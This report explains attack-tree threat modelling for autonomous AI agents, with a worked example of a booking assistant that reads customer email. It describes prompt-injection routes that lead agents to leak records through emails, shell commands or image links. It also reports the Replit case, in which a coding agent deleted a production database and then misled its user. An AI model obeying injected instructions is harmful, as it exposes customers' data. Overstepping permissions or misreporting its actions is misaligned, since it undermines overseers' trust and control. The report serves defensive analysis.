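# Attack trees for autonomous AI agents: goal hijacking, supply-chain compromise and rogue behaviour

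## Agents, their threats and the idea of an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways a particular harm could happen. The harm, such as the theft of a company's customer records, is at the top. The steps that could lead to it are below, followed by the smaller steps that make those possible. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s for safes, email encryption and office computers. They now also draw them for AI agents, which are language models in a software loop that plan, call tools and act on the results with little or no approval at each step.

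Attack trees are an old method with a new use for agents, which can act on what they read. A chatbot that reads a malicious document may give a bad answer. An agent that reads the same document may also have access to a mailbox, a database and a command line, so it could send an email or delete a table. Outsiders can cause such harm by planting instructions in what the agent reads (goal hijacking) or by tampering with a third-party component (supply-chain compromise). An agent can also cause it without an outsider's involvement by going beyond what its user authorised (rogue behaviour).

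### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with a program that supplies it with text, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. One pass through the loop runs as follows:

1. The program assembles a text for the model. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any content that belongs to the task, such as an email or a stored note.
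2. The model produces a plan, or only the next step of one.
3. If the step needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments (a database query, say, or the address and body of an email).
4. The program runs the call, using whatever passwords and keys the deployment provides, and adds the result to the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and produces the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer in place of a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on time or steps.

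The Australian Cyber Security Centre says this connection to other software separates agentic AI from AI that only generates text or images for people to use.

The example used in the rest of this report comes from *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing the risks of agents. A developer who runs a small online booking platform uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as an assistant. The assistant takes instructions from the developer by chat, reads and answers customers' support email, and can query the production database, which holds customer details, bookings and invoices. It does not ask for confirmation before it acts. *MATRA* bases this deployment on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. The example is realistic but does not describe an actual break-in.

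Suppose a customer emails to say that a booking has disappeared. The program passes the email to the model, which plans to look up the booking and writes a query. The program runs the query and returns a row from the database. The model reads the row, drafts a reply and calls the email tool to send it. All of this can happen without the developer watching. The fourth step of the loop is the one that matters for security, because there each result joins the text that shapes the next action. A sentence from a customer's email, or from a database field that a customer filled in, sits in the same text as the developer's request.

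### What an attacker or an error can reach

According to *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026), an attacker can manipulate what surrounds the model, such as its data sources, memory or tool interfaces, without breaking into a server or altering the model itself. The deployment has six places where an attacker could do this. Most of the illustrations below come from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a leader of the OWASP project described in the next pages.

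- Inputs are the emails, web pages, documents and messages that the agent reads. The booking assistant has to accept email from strangers, because answering it is part of the job.
- Memory holds notes that the agent stores in one session and retrieves in another. In an attack on Google's Gemini, planted text entered the long-term memory and still affected the assistant's behaviour weeks later.
- Tools turn text into action. A perfectly sound tool does damage when it receives the wrong arguments: a "clean up old items" function will delete valid records if the agent has come to treat them as old.
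- Credentials decide how far an action reaches. Sotiropoulos gives the case of a coding agent whose powerful access token leaks, during a handover, to an agent with fewer rights. Anyone who can influence the weaker agent can now delete a code repository.
- Components are the parts that other people make or host. They include software packages, models, skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task) and tool servers, which offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP.
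- Other agents send plans and results. If nobody checks who sent a message, an attacker can register a false agent under a copied description and receive or alter the traffic.

Mistakes spread between agents by the same routes as attacks. In one of Sotiropoulos's cases, a detection agent in a network defence system misreads harmless traffic as an attack, and the agents downstream accept the alert and shut services down. The outage would be the same if an attacker had caused the false alert.

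### Why a model cannot firmly separate instructions from data

Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a form field, and a carelessly written program runs it as part of a query. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values to the database separately, so the database treats a value that looks like code as data. *OWASP Top 10 Agents & AI Vulnerabilities*, an engineer's guide, contrasts this with language models, which receive instructions and data that the program has joined into a single string.

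Developers label the parts of that string as operator, user or tool results, and they train models to give the operator's part more weight. But this weighting is a learned tendency, and no mechanism in the model guarantees that it will treat a labelled passage only as information. Instructing the model to ignore every request in incoming content wouldn't work either, because the booking assistant is there to act on such requests. "Please move my booking to Friday" and "please send me the other guests' bookings" are both requests in an email. The sender has a right to ask for the first but not the second, and the wording alone isn't enough to determine this.

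Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text that a model treats as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user. The text can come directly from the attacker (direct prompt injection) or from content that the agent reads while working (indirect prompt injection). The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of phishing emails with malicious prompts, aimed at agents that monitor a mailbox. Van hamme and colleagues compare a successful injection to code injection in an ordinary program, since the new instructions run with the host's existing powers. They hold that existing defences can make success less likely but cannot rule it out.

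Goal hijacking is one possible result of prompt injection. An injected sentence may have no effect, or it may only distort a fact in a summary. The attacker has hijacked the agent's goal once the agent starts working toward the attacker's aim instead of the user's.

### Three threats from the OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community known for its ranked lists of software risks, published the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports that the list took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, with a review board that included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Each entry has a number with the prefix ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*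 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links most entries to a known incident or exploit. These cases are good evidence that the listed problems can happen, but they do not show how often.

ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attackers who manipulate an agent's natural-language input to change its goal. (Some OWASP material uses an earlier name, Agent Behaviour Hijack.) The standard illustration is EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends an organisation an email containing a hidden instruction. An employee who has clicked on nothing suspicious later asks the assistant to summarise the thread. The assistant reads the instruction along with the rest and uses the employee's permissions to send earlier messages and attachments outside the organisation.

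ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, concerns external components that an agent trusts and that can alter its behaviour. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, lists many such components: model weights, prompt templates, datasets, plugins, tool definitions, the descriptions agents use to find one another, registries and update channels. Ordinary software has a supply chain too, but agents may also load components while they run, and a component can do harm through its text alone. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker manipulates the metadata of a tool for the code-hosting service GitHub so that the tool's output suggests follow-up actions. The agent treats the suggestions as guidance and carries them out with its own credentials.

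ASI10, Rogue Agents, is the broadest of the three. In slides still marked "Release Candidate", Sotiropoulos defines rogue agents as compromised or malicious agents that deviate from their intended goals. He adds that they may collude, copy themselves or take over workflows. The causes he lists include repeated injections, compromised components and behavioural drift, which can happen without an attacker. His example is a case of drift, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about what had happened.

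So OWASP's "rogue" includes agents that an outsider has corrupted. *OWASP ASI10*, a commentary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, explains that the entry concerns how an agent acts once it has begun to diverge, while a goal hijack or a tampered component may have caused the divergence. This makes sense for a monitoring team, which sees the behaviour before it knows the cause, but an attack tree has to trace causes. The trees that follow therefore place an outsider's influence in the branch for hijacked instructions or the branch for compromised components, depending on where it came in. The rogue branch holds only harmful behaviour that no outsider directed.

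The narrower definition has practical advantages. Under OWASP's wider definition, the same malicious email would appear in two branches and be counted twice. Attacks and accidents also need different defences. A developer can check where a package came from or restrict which messages reach the agent, but neither precaution helps when a model misreads a legitimate request. Attacks and accidents also need different estimates. Van hamme and colleagues rate an attack partly by the skill it requires, but an accident has no attacker, so they estimate the likelihood of the accident itself.

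The narrower branch still covers a wide range of behaviour, from concealment, as in the Replit case, to a simple mistake in a database command. Microsoft notes in a blog post on the OWASP list that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions were too broad or its boundaries unclear. Some cases will be hard to classify. If a planted instruction triggers an agent and the agent then does far more than the attacker asked, part of the damage could belong under each branch.

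### What a list leaves out

The remaining entries on the OWASP list are tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust. Suppose the developer of the booking platform ticks every entry on the full list that applies. Goal hijack applies because the assistant reads strangers' email, supply-chain compromise because email support comes from a community plugin, and tool misuse because the assistant can run commands. The developer ends up ticking most of the list but learns little about what to fix.

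The ticks do not show the order in which steps must happen. A planted instruction does nothing until the agent reads it, and the agent cannot pass on records that it has not yet fetched. The ticks also do not show which steps depend on each other. For customer records to leak from the booking platform, Van hamme and colleagues require both that someone manipulates the model's behaviour and that the data gets out. A hijacked assistant that cannot send anything outside may do other damage, but it will not leak the records. Finally, the ticks do not show the resulting harm. Tool misuse gets the same tick whether the tool is attached to a test database or to the one that serves paying customers.

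The categories also overlap, because they name different sorts of thing. Goal hijack describes how an attacker gets in, unexpected code execution describes a later step in the attack, and cascading failure describes how damage spreads. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) found threats involving software packages in all ten OWASP categories. For instance, a tool server published under a name one letter away from a popular one abuses a name, a registry and a description at once. The list is still useful as the starting point OWASP intends it to be, since developers can find threats in it that they had never considered, such as poisoned memory.

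### The attack tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, presented the method to a wide readership. Schneier had filed for a patent on it in December 1996. *Attack Tree Origins*, a history by Amenaza, a company in the field, traces the idea to earlier research in the intelligence community.

Schneier's first example of an attack tree is for a safe. The root, or topmost node, is the attacker's goal of opening the safe. Below it are four alternatives, which are to pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be badly installed. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. Further down, eavesdropping to learn the combination is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud. A step that the analyst does not break down further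 is a leaf.

For the booking assistant, a tree with four nodes is enough to show what the ticked list could not:

```
Other customers' booking records reach an outsider   [AND]
├── The assistant follows an instruction hidden in a support email
├── The assistant fetches the records from the booking database
└── The assistant sends the records out of the company
```

The root is now a harm to the business, and the three leaves are the conditions needed to produce it by this route. Because the root is an AND node, the developer can prevent this harm by making any one of the leaves impossible. Nobody can promise to catch every malicious email, so the developer could leave the first leaf as it is and work on the other two by limiting what the assistant may read in the database or who it may write to.

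A tree usually grows as analysts examine it more closely. For example, the assistant might send the records out by email or run a command that transmits them over the network. The third leaf then becomes an OR node with two leaves of its own, and blocking the network command leaves the email route open. A plain AND node records that all three steps are necessary but does not record their order. Analysts who need the order use a sequential AND (SAND) node.

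An attack tree can also describe harm that involves no attacker. Van hamme and colleagues draw a tree for damage to booking records in which the developer asks the assistant to cancel old unpaid bookings. The assistant writes a command that leaves out the restriction to unpaid bookings, so it cancels paid ones too. This damage occurs only if the model produces a wrong but valid command and the database lets the assistant run it. A read-only account would prevent the second condition, however often the first occurred.

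Threat lists and attack trees work well together. *Attack Trees* (2014), Adam Shostack's chapter in a textbook on threat modelling, describes using trees either to find threats or to organise threats found by other means. Van hamme and colleagues do some of both. They start with the harm, ask what would have to be true for it to happen, and then search OWASP's lists and similar catalogues for techniques that could create those conditions. They keep only the techniques that the deployment's architecture permits.

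## How an attack tree is calculated

Analysts give each leaf of an attack tree a value, such as the price of a step or its chance of success. They then work upwards, applying a fixed arithmetic rule for each kind of node to calculate its value from its children's values. The value at the root describes the harm as a whole. Choosing the leaf values takes judgement and research. The rules must also suit the question, because different rules can give quite different numbers for the same tree.

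### The price of opening a safe

Schneier's patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998), puts a price on every leaf of the safe tree, with a warning that the figures are only illustrations:

```
Open the safe                                [OR]    $10,000
├── Learn the combination                    [OR]    $20,000
│   ├── Find it written down                         $75,000
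│   └── Get it from someone who knows it     [OR]    $20,000
│       ├── Bribe that person                        $60,000
│       ├── Blackmail that person                   $100,000
│       ├── Threaten that person                     $20,000
│       └── Eavesdrop                        [AND]   $60,000
│           ├── Listen to the conversation           $20,000
│           └── Get the combination spoken           $40,000
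├── Pick the lock                                    $30,000
├── Cut the safe open                                $10,000
└── Have the safe badly installed                   $100,000
```

An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker has to pay for every step. Eavesdropping therefore costs $60,000, the sum of its $20,000 and $40,000 steps. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker needs only one of them. At $20,000, threats are the cheapest way to get the combination from a person, and also the cheapest way to learn it overall. At the root, the cheapest attack is cutting the safe open for $10,000, so the safe provides $10,000 of protection, and a better lock would not increase that amount.

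The analyst can also calculate the tree for a particular kind of attacker, such as someone without special equipment, who cannot cut the safe, pick the lock or listen in from a distance. The patent gives the excluded leaves an infinite price. An AND node with one infinite child becomes infinite, while an OR node ignores that child. The price at the root of the safe's tree then rises to $20,000, the price of a threat.

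In his 1999 article, Schneier uses the same question to test a countermeasure. He supposes that the owner gives the person who knows the combination a higher salary, which raises the cost of bribery from $20,000 to $80,000. The cost at the root rises only to $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats. Even a very good countermeasure can't raise the cost at the root above that of the next cheapest attack.

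The calculation is reliable only if the analyst has thought of the cheap attacks. Leaving out an alternative under an OR node makes the system look safer than it is, while leaving out a step under an AND node makes it look less safe. The patent suggests adding an "unknown attack" leaf under OR nodes, with a low price if the analyst has spent little time looking for attacks.

### Attack paths

Two analysts can draw differently shaped trees for the same threats. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) therefore gives trees a meaning that does not depend on how they are drawn. In the paper, a tree stands for a collection of attacks, and each attack is a list of the leaves that an attacker has to carry out.

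The collection can be worked out by hand. A leaf gives one attack, which contains only that leaf. An OR node pools the attacks of its children. An AND node joins one attack from each child, in every possible combination. Mauw and Oostdijk's example is a tree for getting a free lunch. One branch requires the diner to order a meal and then leave without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running. This branch gives two attacks, and the whole tree has six.

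The same procedure works on a small tree for the booking assistant. The probabilities in it are invented:

```
Customer records leak                        [AND]
├── An outsider hijacks the assistant        [OR]
│   ├── Through an email                     0.3
│   └── Through a web page                   0.1
└── The records get out                      [OR]
    ├── In a message                         0.5
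    └── In a web request                     0.5
```

Two ways in and two ways out give four attack paths: email and message, email and web request, web page and message, and web page and web request. An attack path is a set of leaves that together reach the root, with every leaf needed to do so. Mauw and Oostdijk also allow sets with unneeded leaves. If a tree listed "steal the key" and "steal the key and distract the guard" as ways through a door, they would count both, although only the first is an attack path as defined here.

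They also let a leaf occur twice in one attack. Repeating a step doesn't change whether the attack is possible, but it raises the cost if the attacker has to pay for the step again. Errors commonly arise over whether a leaf that appears in two places stands for one event or two, and the same problem comes up again with the steps that the branches share.

### Steps in a fixed order

Mauw and Oostdijk's lists don't record the order of the steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) added the order by formally defining the SAND node, which succeeds only if the attacker completes all its children in the stated order. Analysts were already using such nodes, but interpreted them in different ways.

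Their example is an attacker who wants full control of a file server. In one route, the attacker exploits a flaw in the file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted computers, uses that trust to run commands remotely, and then exploits a local flaw to gain full control. Each step relies on the one before, so this is a SAND node. In the other route, the attacker exploits two flaws in the login system in either order, so an ordinary AND node is enough.

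Jhawar and colleagues represent each attack as a small graph with one start and one end, rather than as a plain list. The graph places steps under a SAND node one after another and steps under an AND node side by side. The authors prove that two trees without SAND nodes are equivalent under the new definition exactly when they were equivalent under the old one. An analyst can therefore add order to one part of a tree without reconsidering the rest.

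Nested AND and SAND nodes cannot express every order. For example, if step C needs both A and B, while step D needs only B, no arrangement of the four steps under AND and SAND nodes, using each step once, captures exactly that. Jhawar and colleagues discuss older methods that add links between nodes to allow more general orders, but they find one such method harder to read. The simpler notation is still in use, and *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) applies SAND trees to malware attacks on critical infrastructure, alongside playbooks for incident responders.

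The root of the leak tree is really a SAND node too, because the hijack has to come before the records are sent out. The 0.5 beside "in a message" must therefore be the chance that the message gets out once an outsider controls the assistant, not the chance when nobody has interfered.

### The rules for each kind of value

Each row of the table gives the rules for one question. The OR and AND rules for cost, damage and skill come from Mauw and Oostdijk.

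| Value at the root | OR | AND | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Lowest | Sum | Sum |
| Time of the fastest attack | Shortest | Longest, if steps run side by side | Sum |
| Greatest possible damage | Highest | Sum | Sum |
| Lowest skill that is enough | Lowest | Highest | Highest |
| Chance that the best single path works | Highest | Product | Product, each step given the earlier ones |
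| Chance that any path works, all leaves attempted | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure | Product | Product, each step given the earlier ones |
| Likelihood on an ordinal scale | Highest | Lowest | Lowest |

The products at AND nodes assume that the children are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the chance of another. An ordinal scale is one such as low, medium and high, where the order of the ratings has a meaning but the distances between them do not. Nobody can multiply "medium" by "high", so the rule has to pick one of the existing ratings. (Van hamme and colleagues' scoring scheme and CVSS, a standard score for software flaws, belong with the ranking of risks.)

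Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when this bottom-up method is safe. The result of either rule must not depend on how the children are grouped or ordered, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule. For cost, this means adding the price of a step to the cheaper of two alternatives gives the same result as adding it to both and taking the cheaper total. Under these conditions, trees with the same collection of attacks have the same value at the root.

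The time needed for defence fails the test. Suppose the developer needs three days to block hijacking by email, two days for web pages, and one day for each of the two exits. Blocking an OR node means blocking all its children, so the developer adds up the days. Blocking an AND node means blocking any one child, so the developer picks the one that takes the fewest days. On the tree as drawn, this gives five days for the hijack and two for the exits, so two days at the root. The same tree can also be drawn as a list of its four attack paths. The quickest leaf to block in each path takes one day, so the total is four days. Two days is the right answer, because closing an exit once closes it for both paths that use it, while the list counts that work twice.

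Mauw and Oostdijk put a similar condition on searches such as "show every attack under $100,000", which Schneier runs by deleting the branches that cost more. Deleting branches works for an upper limit on cost, because an attack that costs less than $100,000 in total cannot contain a step that costs more. It fails for a search such as "show every attack that does not cost exactly $10". If one branch of a $15 attack costs $10, the search deletes that branch and leaves an attack with steps missing.

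### Three numbers from one tree

The probabilities in the leak tree give three different values for the root, depending on the rules.

The first calculation assumes that someone attempts all four leaves and that the leaves are independent. Both hijacks fail with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.37. Both exits fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so at least one works with probability 0.75. The root, which is the probability that records leak, is 0.37 × 0.75 = **0.2775**. This figure suits a developer who expects persistent or automated attacks.

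This calculation also fails Mauw and Oostdijk's test, so the analyst has to apply it to a tree in which each leaf appears only once. The four attack paths have probabilities of 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. Treating them as four independent attempts gives 1 − (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 0.35, which is too high because two of the paths rely on the same email.

In the patent, Schneier makes a different mistake. He adds the probabilities of an OR node's children and says that this assumes the children are independent. Addition is correct only if no two children can happen together. His figures for the safe include a 70 per cent chance of picking the lock and an 80 per cent chance of cutting the safe open, which add up to 150 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 94 per cent.

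The second value is the highest product of the probabilities along any single attack path. Email followed by either exit gives 0.3 × 0.5 = **0.15**. This is the chance of success for an attacker who commits to the best route. It also shows the developer which route is most likely to succeed, although here two routes tie. It does not include what an attacker could gain by trying a second route.

The third value uses the ordinal rule, which takes the maximum at OR and the minimum at AND. The better hijack has 0.3 and the better exit has 0.5, so the root is **0.3**, the value of the hardest step on the easiest route. If the leaves had words instead of numbers (web page low, email medium, both exits high), the root would be "medium", and 0.3 carries no more information than that.

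Reading 0.3 as the chance of a leak would normally be a mistake. If an attack needs ten independent steps that each work nine times out of ten, the ordinal rule still gives 0.9, while the chance that all ten work is about 0.35. The ordinal result equals the real chance only in special cases, such as when the easier steps always work whenever a harder one does.

None of the three numbers includes the chance that anyone attacks. The patent draws the safe tree twice to separate the chance that an attack works from the chance that an attacker chooses it. Picking the lock has a 70 per cent chance of working in one version and a 30 per cent chance of being chosen over the alternatives in the other. If the booking platform had a one in five chance of facing a determined attacker this year, the yearly chance of a leak by these routes would be 0.2 × 0.2775, or about 0.06.

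### What an attacker would choose

Estimating whether anyone will attack is difficult, but an attacker's costs and gains provide some evidence. Buldas, Laud and colleagues use a refined attack tree and elementary game theory to decide whether an institution is a realistic target for profit-seeking attackers. They consider an attack unlikely if it would cost the attacker more than it would bring in.

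Suppose the customer records are worth $1,000 to an attacker, and each leaf costs $60 to attempt, paid in advance. The email and message route succeeds with probability 0.15, so it brings in $150 on average and costs $120, for a profit of $30. Adding the web request as a second exit raises the probability of success to 0.225 and the profit to $45. Adding the web page as well raises the probability to 0.2775 but lowers the profit to $37.50. The most profitable plan therefore uses three of the four leaves. An analyst who considered only the best single path, or assumed that the attacker tries everything, would miss this plan. At $80 per leaf, every combination loses money on average, so an attacker motivated by profit would not attempt any of them.

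Finding the best plan soon takes a lot of computing time, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added leaf, from 16 for four leaves to about a trillion for 40. Jürgenson and Willemson give rules for calculating the attacker's exact expected outcome and prove that it is never lower than the result of Buldas and colleagues' method. Their own method's computing time grows exponentially, which they call a serious drawback, and they propose several ways to reduce the computation.

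The reasoning also covers only attackers who want profit. Someone who wants to embarrass the developer may be happy to lose $100 doing it.

### Adding defences to the tree

The patent already allowed trees in which an attack has countermeasures as children, and those countermeasures have further attacks as children. *Foundations of attack-defense trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, formally defines these attack–defence trees and shows how to evaluate them. The example tree *How to open a locked door?* includes attacks, such as brute force and a stolen key, and defences, such as a reinforced door.

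On the booking platform, the developer might require approval before the assistant writes to a new recipient. This defence belongs beside the leaf "in a message". An attacker may in turn have a way around it, such as using an address that the developer approved earlier:

```
In a message                                  0.5
└── Defence: approval for new recipients      stops 0.8
    └── Attack: use an approved address       defeats the defence 0.5
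```

Without the attack on the defence, a message gets out with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With that attack, the defence stops only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the attempts, and the leaf's probability rises to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. These figures again assume independence.

Whether the approval step seems worthwhile depends on which of the three calculations the developer uses. In the simpler case, where nobody can get around the step, the chance of a leak falls from 0.2775 to about 0.20 if the attacker tries everything. The best single path stays at 0.15 and the ordinal result stays at 0.3, because the attacker can still use a web request. If the developer also puts an equally strong defence on web requests, the three values fall to about 0.07, 0.03 and 0.1.

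### Attack leaves and fault leaves

Engineers who study accidents use fault trees, which look much like attack trees. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) notes that both consist of AND and OR nodes and that the literature often treats them alike, although a fault tree breaks an event down into its causes. In the patent, Schneier describes a system's safety as its security "with entropy as the attacker" and says the analysis can be exactly the same.

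The leaves need more care than the nodes. An attack leaf is something a person chooses to do. Its probability is usually the chance of success if someone tries, and whether anyone tries depends on the gain, the cost and the other routes available. A fault leaf happens at some rate whether or not anyone benefits. If the developer blocks one route, an attacker will look for another, but fixing one fault won't make a model that sometimes writes faulty database commands write them more often.

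Converting a rate into a probability also requires an estimate of how much the assistant will be used. Suppose that for one in every 1,000 clean-up requests, the assistant writes a command that cancels paid bookings. With 200 independent requests a year, the chance of at least one such command is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. The rate becomes less reliable the more the requests used to measure it differ from the ones the assistant will receive.

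An attack–fault tree has leaves for both attacks and accidental faults. The analyst has to convert their probabilities to the same period before combining them under an OR node. In the example above, the yearly chance of a leak through a hijack was about 0.06. Suppose the assistant also sends records to the wrong customer by mistake once in every 100,000 replies, and writes 5,000 replies a year. The yearly chance of an accidental leak is then about 0.05. If the two routes are independent, the yearly chance of a leak by at least one of them is about 0.10.

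Attacks and faults can also depend on each other. The patent mentions a way of stealing money from a bank that works only during an accidental fire. The fire is a fault leaf, the theft is an attack leaf, and the harm requires both, in that order. The analyst cannot simply multiply the two probabilities, because an attacker can wait for the fault. Suppose a mistake leaves the booking database open to the internet on one day in a hundred. A thief who tries on a random day has a 1 per cent chance of finding it open, but one who checks every day will eventually find it open.

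## Building a tree for a particular agent

The arithmetic gives a number for any tree, even one that omits the most likely attack. So an analyst must first find out which harms the owner fears, which routes could lead to them and which of those routes the software makes impossible. *MATRA*, by Van hamme and colleagues, sets out a procedure for this that draws on a NIST risk-assessment guide. The analyst maps the system, works out what its owner could lose, builds a tree for each serious loss and then rates the risks. Starting from the losses keeps the work manageable because the analyst can leave out weaknesses that lead to no serious loss.

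### Mapping the system

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram from the architecture documents, source code and configuration. The diagram shows the programs, data stores, external people and services, and the paths between them. It also marks trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

In the booking example, OpenClaw runs on the developer's workstation. Its central program, the gateway, passes text between the messaging channels, the tools and the language model (Anthropic's Claude, reached over the internet). The developer chats with the assistant in the messaging app Telegram. The tools let the assistant run shell commands, control a web browser, read and change files, send messages and search its long-term memory. The assistant queries the production database through shell commands. Its working folder contains the platform's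 source code, the deployment scripts and a file with the database password and the keys for outside services.

The map shows how far a problem in one place can spread. The database the assistant queries also serves the public website, the payment process and the reporting dashboard, so damage to it directly affects paying customers. The password file is in the assistant's ordinary working folder.

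The map also shows how much a safeguard covers. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, a closed-off environment in which programs can run without network access. The developer in the example has left it at its default setting, which is off. Even when the sandbox is on, only shell commands and file operations run inside it. The browser and the messaging tool run outside, alongside the gateway. A developer who assumed the sandbox contained the whole assistant would overlook every attack route that uses those two tools.

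### Assets, threat sources and losses

Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets on the map: the API credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the assistant software, the production database and the platform's customers. The customers count as an asset because the assistant writes to them in the developer's name, and an attacker who controlled the assistant could use their trust to ask for their passwords.

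The analyst then decides who or what could realistically cause a loss. NIST's guide offers a long list of threat sources, from lone insiders to states. The analyst keeps attackers only if they have a credible motive and a way to reach the system, and adds accidents if the system can cause harm by itself. Four sources remain for the booking assistant:

- A malicious customer has little technical skill but can email the assistant like any other customer. Van hamme and colleagues consider this the most realistic attacker.
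- A competitor has moderate skill and wants the customer database or the source code. Its way in is an email or a web page that it has prepared for the assistant to read.
- An opportunistic outsider, with low to moderate skill, plants instructions in web content that the assistant may come across while browsing.
- Accidents, such as a faulty database command, need no attacker.

None of these four sources makes or hosts a part of the assistant. A tree for compromised components therefore needs a fifth source, suppliers, which NIST's list includes. For example, whoever wrote the community email plugin could use it to attack the developer.

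For each asset, the analyst asks the owner how much it would harm the business if a given source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when the wrong person sees the asset, integrity when someone or something wrongly alters it, and availability when people cannot use it. The owner answers low, moderate or high. Low means limited damage and a straightforward recovery. High means major disruption or large losses, with a slow recovery or none. The answer can depend on the source. For example, a loss of confidentiality for the API credentials rates high if an attacker causes it, but low if it happens by accident.

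From these answers, Van hamme and colleagues derive nine impact scenarios, eight of which they rate high:

| Scenario | Asset | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS1 | API credentials | Keys leak | High |
| IS2 | Messaging accounts | Customers or contacts receive unauthorised messages | High |
| IS3 | Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| IS4 | History and memory | False or hostile notes enter long-term memory | Moderate |
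| IS5 | Database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| IS6 | Database | Customers' personal details and bookings leak | High |
| IS7 | Assistant software | A changed setting weakens security controls | High |
| IS8 | Database | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
| IS9 | Customers | Messages from the assistant trick customers into revealing secrets | High |

Each scenario takes the highest rating that any source received, which can mislead an analyst. Based on the owner's answers, accidental corruption of the database is rated moderate and deliberate corruption high, so IS8 counts as high even in a tree about an accident. A real owner might want separate scenarios for the two.

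The other problem is that none of the nine scenarios covers deliberate tampering with the workspace files, even though it has a high rating in the answers. Those files include the platform's source code, so an attacker who changed them could affect every customer the next time the developer released an update. An analyst can catch gaps like this by checking that every high rating leads to at least one tree.

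### From a harm to concrete routes

Each scenario becomes the root of a tree. The analyst first names the objectives, which are the conditions that must all hold for the harm to happen, and then lists techniques, which are general methods of achieving each objective. Finally, the analyst turns each technique into one or more vectors, which are the specific ways of using it in this deployment and form the leaves of the tree. For example, the technique "indirect prompt injection" might become the vector "indirect prompt injection through a support email".

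Every scenario in the OpenClaw trees has two objectives. First, the attacker must manipulate the model's behaviour. The second objective depends on the kind of loss. The data must get out for a leak, the assistant must carry out an unauthorised action for corruption, and it must use excessive resources for a disruption. In an accident, unexpected behaviour by the model replaces manipulation.

IS6, the theft of customer records, is the example that Van hamme and colleagues work through most fully. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The lookup and the theft can then happen within a single turn of the assistant. The tree below combines this attack with the other routes that the paper describes for email and for leaks:

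```
IS6: Customers' personal details and bookings leak            [AND]
├── Objective: manipulate the model's behaviour               [OR]
│   ├── Technique: direct prompt injection
│   │   └── Vector: instructions in a support email
│   └── Technique: indirect prompt injection
│       └── Vector: instructions hidden in an attachment
└── Objective: move the data outside the trust boundary       [OR]
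    ├── Technique: exfiltration through a tool                [OR]
    │   ├── Vector: a shell command that uses the network
    │   └── Vector: an outgoing email
    └── Technique: exfiltration through displayed content     [OR]
        ├── Vector: an image in a Telegram reply
        └── Vector: a link in a Telegram reply
```

Exfiltration means moving data out of the system without permission. In the last two vectors, the assistant sends its reply to the developer, not the attacker, but the reply contains a web address that points to the attacker's server and includes the stolen data. If the address is for an image, Telegram delivers the data by fetching the image automatically, whereas an ordinary link delivers it only if the developer clicks.

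The tree has eight attack paths, because each of the two ways in can lead to any of the four exits. Turning on the sandbox blocks only the shell command, which leaves six paths. The two injection vectors are very similar, since the same customer writes the email and the attachment. An analyst could merge them without changing which exits the developer needs to close.

Van hamme and colleagues mention that the browser, which runs outside the sandbox, can also carry data out. An analyst could cover this route by adding a third vector under exfiltration through a tool.

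The tree also has no leaf for fetching the records, which the simpler tree near the start of this reference listed as a separate condition. In IS6, the lookup is part of what the manipulated model does, because the assistant can already read the whole database. This shortens the tree but leaves nowhere to attach an obvious defence, which is to limit the assistant to the records of the customer it is answering. If the developer is considering such a limit, the lookup should be a third objective.

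The architecture also determines what to leave out. The tree for corrupted bookings has no exfiltration vectors, because the data can be damaged without leaving the company. Expensive database queries appear only in the tree for IS5. In that scenario, a competitor plants an instruction in a web page that the developer has asked the assistant to research, and the assistant runs a query so large that the booking platform stops working. Restricting each tree to routes that could lead to its root keeps the analyst from counting the same exposure several times.

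### Preconditions, execution and impact

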